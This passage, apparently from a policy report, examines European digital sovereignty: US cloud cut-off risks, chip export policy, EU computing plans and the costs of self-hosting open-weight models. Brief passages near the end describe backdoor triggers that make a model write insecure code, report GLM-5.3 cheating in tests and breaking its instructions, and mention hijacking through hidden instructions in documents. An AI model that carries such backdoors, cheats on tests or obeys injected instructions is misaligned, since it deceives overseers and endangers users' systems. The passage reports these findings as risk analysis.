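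The National Assembly's inquiry returned to the subject in May 2026. Chatelain repeatedly asked Microsoft whether it would have to hand over data if a US judge confirmed an order and every appeal failed. De Bilbao replied that Microsoft contests such orders and had never disclosed the data of a European public administration. She said there had been one case involving a private company in three years. Microsoft's reports list two customers in the EU or EFTA in 2025 alone, so she may have left out the US government contractor or meant only France. Google's representative said the company obeys court orders in every country where it operates. He could say little about intelligence requests, because US law lets Google publish only broad ranges, such as "0 to 500".

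The senators were at least as critical of their own government. In 2019 France had set up a national platform for health data, intended partly for AI research, and put it on Microsoft's Azure cloud for what was meant to be two years. It was still there six years later. Documents the inquiry obtained suggested that a French provider could have met the security requirements, but at a higher cost and five to eight months later. The health ministry maintained that only Microsoft met all its needs. Whoever was right, the ministry had saved a few months in 2019 but made leaving much more expensive, a typical case of lock-in.

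### How a cut-off would work

The Sénat said a foreign government could put pressure on France by misusing data it had obtained or by restricting access to services that Europeans depend on. Because of the second danger, the inquiry rejected Bleu, the French-owned operator of Microsoft's technology, as a lasting solution.

By December, the fear of being cut off had entered definitions of digital sovereignty. In *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report on a Senate bill, Richard (2025) divided digital sovereignty into control of data, reliable operation, and "technological sovereignty", meaning that no foreign state can force a provider to refuse or cut off national customers. Few of the arguments over Safe Harbour or Privacy Shield had touched on this risk.

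The general cut-off Chatelain describes, often called a "kill switch", would resemble a trade embargo. The US government would use its export-control powers to forbid sales of software and services to European customers. Cloud services, including closed AI models, would stop at once, and customers would lose access to whatever they had stored there. Programs on customers' own machines would keep running but become less secure without updates. Microsoft's technology director in France estimated that the risk would become serious after a number of half-years, but Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency, said the situation would quickly become untenable.

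The main objection is that American companies would lose enormously from a cutoff. Chatelain estimates that they earn roughly a third of their revenue in Europe, and de Bilbao said that using a kill switch would be suicidal for Microsoft. In April 2025, two weeks before the Associated Press story, Microsoft had promised to fight suspension orders in court. It had also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. Amazon promises customers of its European Sovereign Cloud 12 months' notice before ending a service. Google says that it would give customers its code if it had to stop serving them, though its representative admitted that customers would need engineers who could use it.

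These promises are probably sincere and would help if a company itself wanted to leave Europe, but they offer much less protection against a government order. Chatelain doubts that Amazon's notice period would survive a presidential decree. Companies also tend to comply with sanctions before contesting them. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and restored them only after Nayara went to court. The sanctions were the EU's own, which made it hard for Brussels to object to the principle of cutting off customers to comply with sanctions.

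A complete cut-off of Europe still looked very unlikely in 2025, because it would have hurt the US nearly as much. It was more plausible that Washington would act against one person, institution or company, which would have done the US little harm, or use the threat of a cut-off in trade negotiations. A buyer could reasonably ignore the risk of a complete cut-off for ordinary office work and still take the other risks seriously, especially if the buyer was a court or a regulator.

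### Washington goes from rationing chips to promoting them

US policy on technology exports changed direction during the same months. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country was limited to about 50,000 advanced GPUs over the following years, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators.

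Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, so the rule divided the single market. Poland, Portugal and Austria were among the 17 left out. Virkkunen and the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, protested on the day of the announcement, arguing that it was in America's own interest to let the EU buy chips without limits.

The diffusion rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, the first time the US had controlled weights in this way. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were customers who only used a closed model over the internet. The limit on access to the models themselves came in June 2026.

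The Trump administration announced the repeal of the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened US companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. European governments were relieved, but the repeal removed the published limits without giving countries a general right to buy chips. The administration preferred to negotiate with individual governments, and that same week announced large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

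Meanwhile, the Trump administration was attacking EU digital regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President JD Vance told European leaders that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and that the US would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Ten days later, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to digital taxes and fines on US companies. In August, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats in Europe to lobby against the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

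The White House set out the positive side of the policy in its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July. The plan called for the US to export all the layers of its AI technology to any country willing to join an American "AI alliance". It warned that allies would otherwise turn to rivals, mainly China, whose companies were selling chips and giving away strong open-weight models.

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order to carry this out. The order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages for particular countries or regions. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), a package includes hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as healthcare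 and education. The government chooses among the proposals and can support the winners with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The Commerce Department opened the programme in October by asking industry how it should work.

One reason to sell whole packages is that Huawei can offer a government chips, networks and data centres together, often with Chinese state finance. Nvidia and Microsoft were already selling plenty abroad, but the US had no equivalent package. Another reason is that each layer encourages use of the others. A ministry that buys American chips will find it easiest to run software written for them, and its staff will then learn American tools. The sales also help to pay for the next generation of models. The order states the aim of reducing "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", but no comparable aim of reducing dependence on the US.

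The Biden and Trump administrations had more similar ideas about power than it seems. Biden's officials wanted to keep influence by deciding who could buy scarce chips, while Trump's wanted to gain it by having everyone buy them. Either way, buyers would depend on Washington's goodwill. The American offer could still be the better one for a country choosing between American and Chinese equipment, but Europeans were more interested in whether they could have a third option.

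### Brussels plans its own computing

The Commission first responded with plans to expand computing capacity. At the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres. Most of the money was supposed to come from private investors. The AI Continent Action Plan followed on 9 April. It covered computing, data, skills, the use of AI in industry and simpler regulation, and it announced the law that became the Cloud and AI Development Act. It also aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

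An AI factory is a public supercomputer with staff who help start-ups, small companies and researchers train and test models. A gigafactory is a much larger centre, run mainly as a business, where companies could train frontier models.

| | AI factories | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to about 25,000 advanced AI chips | About 100,000 advanced AI chips each |
| Number | 19 chosen by October 2025 | Up to 5 planned |
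| Money | About €10 billion from the EU and member states for 2021 to 2027, including supercomputers | €20 billion fund; estimated cost of €3 billion to €5 billion each |
| Position at the end of 2025 | Several in operation, others being built or upgraded | None chosen |

By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in the gigafactories, covering 60 sites in 16 countries, from groups that together hoped to buy at least three million advanced chips. The submissions were free and not binding, so they are better evidence of enthusiasm than of available money. The Commission had hoped to open the formal competition by the end of 2025, but the EU first had to change the regulation governing its supercomputing programme. Governments approved that change in January 2026.

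By then the planned size of a gigafactory was less impressive than when the Commission first described it. Elon Musk's xAI already had about 200,000 GPUs at its site in Memphis in 2025, and OpenAI and its partners had announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. A gigafactory would be fairly ordinary by the time anyone could use it.

The centres would also leave Europe dependent on American chips for expansion. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that houses one of the AI factories, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and the gigafactories would almost certainly use Nvidia too. Europe would still gain somewhere to train and run models that no US cloud company could switch off, which seems worth having. It is harder to say whether there are enough European customers to fill five such centres.

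### EuroStack and the demand side

A group of researchers, politicians and companies thought customers were the real problem. Their proposal, EuroStack, grew out of a meeting at the European Parliament in September 2024. In February 2025 the economist Francesca Bria and two colleagues published a detailed version with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They wanted Europe to build up every layer from raw materials and chips to cloud services, data and AI, and estimated the cost at €300 billion over ten years.

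In March, about 100 companies and associations, including Airbus, OVHcloud and Proton, wrote to the Commission in support of the idea. They emphasised orders more than subsidies, arguing that if public bodies had to buy part of their technology from European suppliers, those suppliers could borrow, hire and improve. The signatories also wanted suppliers to combine existing products into complete services, which Gaia-X had never delivered.

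This is a better diagnosis than the one behind Cloudwatt and Numergy, which had investors but not enough customers. But in the early years, public bodies would still pay more for products that might be worse. Many of the signatories would profit directly from such a rule. Critics also feared that the EU would provoke American retaliation and spread its money over too many layers. A more selective plan could concentrate on the layers where Europe already has capable companies, such as cloud hosting and applications, and accept dependence on foreign chips for now. Some EuroStack supporters would probably settle for that.

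The Commission tried a modest version with its own money. In October 2025 it invited bids for cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years and published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework to judge them. The five grades explained earlier are used to decide which bidders qualify. Those that do receive a sovereignty score, a weighted average of the eight objectives. The supply chain counts for 20% of the score, law and jurisdiction for 10%, and environmental sustainability for 5%. The objective on data and AI includes whether models are developed and run under European control.

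CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, disliked the average because a bidder could make up for weakness on foreign ownership or law with points for something else. The minimum grades limit this, but CISPE was right about bidders above the minimum. The Commission chose a group of companies that includes S3NS, as Google's representative told the French National Assembly, so a purchase meant to promote sovereignty included Google technology under French control. The amount was tiny compared with what European governments spend on American software. The purchase mattered mostly because it gave other public buyers a method they could copy.

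National leaders took up the subject at a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wanted governments to be early customers for European technology, and companies promised more than €12 billion of investment. All the member states backed the declaration, described earlier, on the freedom to choose technology. France and Germany set up a task force, whose work led to their joint criteria of 2026. Neither the declaration nor the investment promises created a legal duty to buy European.

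### Forty billion dollars of American chips

Between the April plan and the November summit, the EU promised to buy more from the United States. Trump had threatened high tariffs on European goods, and on 21 August 2025 the two sides published a joint statement with the terms of a truce. Most European exports would face a US tariff of no more than 15%. In return, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with those of the US, to stop the technology from reaching "destinations of concern".

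The Commission doesn't buy chips on that scale and cannot order companies to do so. The promise was a political forecast of what European buyers would probably want anyway. At roughly $40,000 each, $40 billion would pay for a million chips, twice as many as five gigafactories would need. The promise fitted the AI Continent plan quite well, since Europe could not build the gigafactories without Nvidia.

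The purchase fitted the goal of independence much less well. The security requirements would give Washington a say in who could use European computing centres, even where Europeans owned the buildings and ran the machines. The purchase was supposed to bring stability, but it gave the EU very little protection from further threats. Four days after the statement, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against US companies. He did not name the EU, but few in Brussels doubted that it was a target.

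### Where the two policies parted

On 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers must document each model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, its developer must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission could enforce these duties only from August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed a voluntary code on how to comply, but Meta refused.

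The US had no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws he considered too burdensome. Europe was narrowing the gap slightly. Merz and Macron called for a delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses at the Berlin summit, and the Commission proposed one the next day.

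The AI Act does little to reduce dependence on American developers. The EU can require models sold in Europe to be safe, but the Act doesn't oblige developers to keep selling them there. Stricter rules might even give developers a reason to delay or skip a European launch.

**Export of technology.** Washington had the legal powers to offer chips and models to friends and withhold them from others, and it treated them accordingly. The EU had no similar programme to sell a European stack abroad, and it had little of a stack to sell. Its strongest source of leverage is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines capable of printing the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government, not the Commission, decides on ASML's export licences, and the machines contain American parts, which gives Washington influence over them too. Europe could perhaps use ASML to deter a general cut-off, but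 it could hardly use it to resolve a case as small as one prosecutor's loss of email access.

The US government bought American AI without needing to argue about sovereignty. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies for a dollar, and Google offered its models for 47 cents per agency. One of Trump's July orders required agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of political neutrality, so the government was also using its purchases to influence how models behave.

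European buyers have less freedom because EU law and the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement generally forbid them to exclude a bidder for its nationality, unless they can justify it on grounds such as security. Members of the Sénat inquiry wanted to change this with a general European preference, modelled on the Buy American Act. They had found that even existing French rules had limited effect. The education ministry, for example, had signed a large contract for Microsoft products shortly after telling local school authorities to stop introducing Microsoft's and Google's online office software.

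The Senate's own bill shows how hard the change is in practice. Its first version would have required every public body to protect all public data in the cloud from foreign law. Richard objected that this would probably break the rules against discrimination and would be too much for small towns, most of which have no professional buyer. SecNumCloud-qualified services cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones. The Senate's law committee therefore limited the duty to sensitive data, exempted municipalities with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants, allowed exceptions for others in difficulty, and delayed the start until January 2030.

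## 2025 and 2026: How companies run open-weight models themselves, and what it costs

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Companies could already download good models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, released six months earlier with 405 billion weights. But reasoning models were new, and the best-known one, OpenAI's o1, was available only through OpenAI and its partners. R1 did about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the American research group Epoch AI, puts R1's cost at a thirtieth of o1's.

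A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. European IT departments were interested for more practical reasons. DeepSeek used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It also published six smaller models trained on R1's answers, the smallest of which could run on a laptop, so an engineer could try one in an afternoon without asking a supplier for a quote. Many companies distrusted DeepSeek's own app, which sent users' data to China and which the Italian data-protection authority blocked within days. They could avoid the app by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

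R1 was a smaller technical advance than the excitement suggested. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that it was 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out, whereas Llama 3.1 had been only 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, later judged that R1 did no economically valuable work, but that two Chinese open-weight models of 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, can do many programming and agent tasks. (An agent is a model that carries out a job in many steps, using other software.) That seems too harsh on R1, but R1 probably did persuade companies that self-hosting was possible well before open-weight models were good enough for their harder work.

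### The parts of a working installation

Suppose that an insurer with 2,000 employees wants an assistant that can answer questions about its policies, summarise claims and help its programmers.

The insurer starts by downloading the weights, usually from Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts most public models. It should keep its own copy, since a developer can withdraw a model from the site. It should also choose a file format that holds only numbers, because some older formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. Then it has to read the licence. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow nearly everything, but Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, grant no rights to companies based in the EU. Meta could sue the insurer for using the model, though it couldn't switch off a copy on the insurer's server.

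The model has to fit into the memory of the accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) that run it. At the usual precision each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H100 has 80. Engineers can round the weights to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. At four bits per weight the same model takes 35 gigabytes and fits on one H100, usually with some loss of quality.

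The server also needs memory for conversations, because it stores intermediate results for every token it has read to avoid computing them again for each new word. For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, these results take up about a third of a megabyte per token. If 50 employees each load a report of 10,000 tokens, their conversations take up about 160 gigabytes, more than the model itself. People who plan their hardware around the size of the download often run out of memory for this reason.

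Most of the largest open-weight models use only a small part of their weights for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion at a time. This makes such models fast for their size, but all the weights still have to be in memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in December 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to 송 (2026) for the Korean news site Wikitree. Even at four bits each, the weights alone take 1,400 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s.

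The model then needs serving software, also called an inference server. Mount Sinai uses Ollama, and larger installations often use vLLM or SGLang, which are also free. Their main technique is batching, which means processing dozens of requests together and adding a new one whenever another finishes. This helps because a GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and a single fetch can serve many users. Each answer arrives a little more slowly, but total output rises many times over. The Magdeburg hospital's 25 tokens a second is presumably the speed of one conversation rather than the server's total capacity.

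These servers accept requests in the format that OpenAI designed for its own service, which most of the industry has copied. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried Moonshot's model on the day it came out, using a general command that works with any service in that format. The insurer's programmers can therefore replace one model with another by changing an address and a name. They still have to test whether the new model answers as well.

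No public model was trained on the insurer's policies, so the next part of the system is retrieval. A program cuts the company's documents into passages, and a small "embedding" model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks about flood cover, the system finds the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's and adds them to the model's prompt along with the question. One common mistake is to use an embedding model run by an outside company, which then receives every document in the archive, even if the insurer has secured its chat window. Another is to let the search ignore access rights, so that an apprentice can get payroll data from the assistant.

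Fine-tuning means training the model further on the company's own examples. Most companies train only a small set of extra weights, which takes a few GPUs and perhaps a day. It works well for teaching a model a format or a house style, such as the layout of a claims letter. It works less well for facts, which change over time. Retrieval can supply those along with a reference. Fine-tuning also creates some lock-in, because the extra weights work only with the model they were trained for. The examples are worth keeping, because the insurer can use them again to fine-tune a successor model.

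Few companies want to send every request to the local model. A gateway, a program between the employees and the models, routes each request. An insurer's gateway might keep anything with a customer's name on the company's own machines and send a hard programming question to a closed model in the United States. The rules can be as crude as one route per department, or another small model can classify each request. When the local server is full, some gateways automatically send requests to the outside service, so confidential text leaves the company. Requests containing confidential text should wait for the local server instead.

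The gateway is also the natural place to keep logs. The insurer needs to record who asked what, which model and version produced the answer, which documents the search supplied, and how many tokens the request used. Without these records, it can't investigate a wrong answer or work out what the system costs. The logs contain the same confidential text as the requests, so the insurer needs to protect them the same way and set a date for deleting them.

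The last part is a fallback, a second model that can take over if the first becomes unavailable. A company that mostly uses a closed model gets the most independence for its money by self-hosting the fallback, since the local model only has to be good enough for the work that can't wait. But an untested fallback is worth little, because prompts refined for one model often do worse on another, and a server that handles ten testers may fail under 2,000 employees. The insurer could keep a few hundred real questions with approved answers, run them on both models every month, and occasionally switch a department to the fallback for a day.

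Hugging Face itself has needed such a substitute. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to investigate a breach because leading US models refused to help under their safety rules. The closed models were running normally at the time, with no government cut-off or account closure by a supplier.

### What a million tokens costs

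Services charge by the token, so it helps to express the cost of a machine in the same way:

dollars per million tokens = hourly machine cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the machine's capacity that people use, averaged over day and night. Suppose the insurer rents a server with eight GPUs for $24 an hour, and the server can process 5,000 tokens a second with good batching. At full use, a million tokens cost $1.33. At 20% use, they cost $6.67, because the rent stays the same while the output falls by four fifths. If an outside service charges $5 per million tokens, the insurer breaks even at about 27% use.

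A 40-hour working week is only 24% of all the hours in a week, so a server kept completely busy from nine to five, Monday to Friday, and idle otherwise would still cost more than the $5 service. To break even, the insurer needs to process about 115 million tokens every day. If each employee uses 60,000 tokens a day, which is a lot of summarising, that takes more than 1,900 people working seven days a week. Companies that benefit from self-hosting tend to have work to run overnight, such as sorting an archive of old claims, or programmers whose agents can each use several million tokens a day.

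Throughput matters just as much. If the server handled one conversation at a time at 25 tokens a second, a single GPU at $3 an hour would produce text at $33 per million tokens, even with no idle time. Costs per token can easily differ by a factor of ten between two companies with identical machines.

The formula leaves out staff costs. Engineers have to install new versions, repair the search, watch the logs and fix security holes. Researchers have found several serious holes in popular inference servers. The server costs about $210,000 a year. If staff and security add $300,000, which would pay for two or three engineers in much of Europe, the break-even point against the $5 service rises from 27% to 65% of the server's capacity. Adding a second server as a spare raises it to 91% of the first one's capacity.

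Prices in late 2026 change the calculation. Willison reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Most office work involves more reading than writing, so the table assumes three input tokens for each output token, which gives an average price per million tokens of $4 for Kimi and $8 for Opus. It uses the same assumed costs for machines and staff. The last column is for a model of Kimi's size, which would need three eight-GPU H100 servers, and assumes that together they also process 5,000 tokens a second.

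| Price of the outside service, per million tokens | Break-even use: one server | One server, plus $300,000 a year for staff and security | Three servers, plus the same staff and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 (the example above) | 27% | 65% | Never |
| $4 (Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot) | 33% | 81% | Never |
| $8 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 17% | 40% | 74% |

On these assumptions, a company that wants the strongest open-weight model can't run it as cheaply as Moonshot sells it, because Moonshot's machines serve customers in every time zone and are rarely idle. A company that would otherwise buy Opus could save money only if it used the open-weight model very heavily. The insurer would pay less in the one-server columns, but a model that fits on one such server is weaker than Opus.

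Prices per token are also only a rough guide to the cost of a finished job, since some models need many more tokens than others. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, which 송 describes, a task cost $2.11 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.8 times as much with Opus 5.5, a wider gap than you would expect from their prices per token. Kimi was slower and gave longer answers. The insurer would get a better estimate by running a hundred of its own claims through each model and comparing the bills.

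Buying a server is cheaper per hour than renting one if the company is sure to use it. A machine that costs $300,000 and lasts four years costs $8.56 an hour, and ten kilowatts of electricity at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $2.50. The total is less than half of the $24 rent, not counting space and repairs. But the owner pays whether or not anybody uses the machine, and better ones keep appearing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the speed at which chips run models can improve by much more than their raw computing speed suggests. A company that bought its servers in 2024 is therefore competing with services that use 2026 chips.

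Anyone may host a model under a permissive licence, so a cheaper option than self-hosting is for the insurer to buy Kimi or a smaller model by the token from a European cloud company. That company can read the text the insurer sends and can stop the service, so this is not self-hosting. But the insurer can move to another host that runs the same weights, which it can't do with a closed model that only one company offers. This may well be the best bargain for firms with moderate use, and many that ask for self-hosting would probably be content with it.

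For most companies, saving money is a weak reason to self-host. The stronger reasons are confidentiality, control over the model version, and protection against a provider cutting off access, but these are worth paying for only in some departments.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Whether running an open-weight model is worthwhile also depends on how much quality a company gives up. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, measures this by how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had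 the highest score of any model, at 368.

The method adds a day to the figure every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The method also counts only models the public can use, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

On Epoch AI's own index of general ability, the best open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, a gap it compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of this index restricted to cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that version, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two groups measure the lag in much the same way, by finding when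 closed models had the same score, and the difference between three months and seven comes largely from the tasks and the model.

Open-weight models seem to fall further behind the frontier on longer and less familiar tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks and seven on long ones. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up. Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, which few developers can have trained for.

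Developers can, however, train for tests whose questions are public, on purpose or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests, eight of them private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. A company's own claims and contracts are more like the private tests, because developers haven't trained on them. The paper's data are older than Raschka's, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may have changed these gaps, but the difference between public and private tests is a good reason to treat 93 days as a lower estimate.

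It also found that the gap had been smallest around the time of R1 and had grown since. Raschka's figures for individual models don't show that, because they put R1 further behind than both Llama 3.1 and the first Kimi K3. The trend depends so much on the choice of test that forecasts based on it deserve little trust. In *Prediction*, Dborin, a founder of the model-running software company Doubleword, extended one such curve and expected an open model to catch up with the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka counted his 93 days on that same date.

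A delay of three or even nine months behind closed models hardly matters for translation, summaries and sorting incoming mail, since closed models could do these jobs well before then. The newsletter Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in such repetitive automation. It adds that closed developers could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their many users. The delay matters most in long programming jobs, research and defence against hackers, who may be using the newest model.

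For an ordinary company, the most important qualification is that the 93-day lag applies to a model with 2.8 trillion weights, which needs several servers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year. A hospital with one GPU can expect a lag closer to a year than to three months.

**Mistral.** Mistral, the Paris company that is Europe's best-known developer, is not among the leaders on any of these lists. Kimi has the highest score of all open-weight models on Raschka's index, so Mistral's models must be at least 93 days behind the closed frontier, and probably much further. When Mistral published Large 3, its biggest open-weight model, in December 2025, it compared the model in its own charts with DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, Chinese models released four or five months earlier. Epoch AI had just estimated that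 the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier, so Large 3 was roughly seven or eight months behind at release. It also had no reasoning version at first, which put it at a further disadvantage on hard problems.

Mistral's models have other advantages for a European buyer. Large 3 has 675 billion weights and fits on a single eight-GPU server, and its Apache licence has no clause about where the user lives. Mistral also publishes small models that run on one GPU. It keeps the weights of some other models private but will install them on a customer's own machines under contract. The customer then keeps its data in-house and can keep running its copy, though it depends on Mistral for the right to do so. A bank that wants a supplier it can telephone, under a law it knows, may accept the eight-month disadvantage, but a software company probably would not.

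### Chinese weights on European machines

The strongest open-weight model in late 2026 is Chinese. A company that refuses to use a Chinese model can use Ergo instead, but Ergo is American and, by Raschka's measure, about three months behind.

Running Chinese weights locally removes two of the risks people usually worry about. The weights are numbers and can't send data to Beijing, as long as the company also checks the code that comes with them and blocks the server's internet connections. DeepSeek and the Chinese government can't switch the model off either. In these two respects, an engineer in Munich is safer running Kimi on a local server than using an American closed model, and much safer than using Moonshot's hosted Kimi service.

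A company that runs an open-weight model itself still gets the behaviour the model was trained to have. Chinese law requires public AI services to respect "core socialist values", and local copies of R1 have avoided or distorted questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. This should concern a newspaper or a school, though it may not concern an insurer. The bias can also affect tasks that seem unrelated to politics, such as coding. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1, run from its public weights, wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and 27% of the time when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Inspecting the model file would not have revealed this. CrowdStrike thought that it was more likely to be a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

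A developer could also plant harmful behaviour deliberately, such as by training a model to write safe code until it sees a certain phrase and insecure code after that. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that such a trigger can survive the usual safety training. Tests can find bad behaviour but can't prove that there is none, and this is true of American and French weights as well. The practical defence is to give the model only the access it needs and have other people or programs check its code.

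Some faults in Chinese models are unrelated to their origin. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which the model cheated and broke its instructions. American models have done the same in other tests. Self-hosting makes such behaviour easier to record but does not prevent it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. It also found that GLM-5.2 was possibly more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of an agent. CAISI is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese products, so its favourable finding on hijacking is the more convincing of the two. That finding is also more useful to a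 company whose assistant reads letters from outside the company.

The remaining worry is the supply of new models, and it became concrete in 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June between Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Gradient Flow advised companies to stop assuming that every future Chinese model would be open.

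On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies, involving large models, agents and computing clusters, to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The banned exports would include technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports, citing a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, that the rules would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

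The draft controls exclude technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper, so a European company can keep using the open-weight models it has. The commerce ministry told the state news agency Xinhua that new open-source releases would get an automatic licence, issued more or less on application (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports the ministry's assurance that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

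Even with an automatic licence, the developer has to apply, the ministry learns what is coming, and a later government decision could make the procedure less automatic. Registration began on the day of the draft, a month before the consultation was due to close. The commerce ministry's announcement, 商务部 (2026), requires companies to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, until the final list takes effect. According to the same state-linked account, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, quickly completed registration and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad. Neither company had confirmed this when the news appeared.

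China's export rules restrict self-hosting more than online use. A Chinese developer may let foreigners use even a restricted model through a website, an app or a paid online service, because the technology stays in China. Installing the same model on servers abroad counts as an export, though the rules exempt light versions on a user's own device and set easier terms for a Chinese company's own cloud abroad. A European bank would therefore need Beijing's permission to run a private, unpublished version of such a model in its own data centre. It could use the model online without permission, but would have to send its data to China. Biden's chip rule similarly required a licence to export the weights of the strongest closed models, but not to use them online.

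If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, European companies could keep using the ones they already had. The insurer's copy of Kimi would work as well as before, but it would fall steadily further behind the best closed models. To replace it with something better, the insurer would have to wait for Amazon, Mistral or another developer to publish a stronger open-weight model.

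## Spring 2026: What companies said, what they bought and what suppliers sold as sovereign

By the spring of 2026, a European company with enough money and engineers could do much of its work without American closed models. Consultants, trade associations and research institutes were asking companies whether they intended to, and most managers said they were worried about depending on US suppliers. What they had done about it is harder to tell, because many surveys grouped leaving a supplier with much smaller steps, such as encrypting files or hiring a second supplier.

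### Worries, plans and purchases

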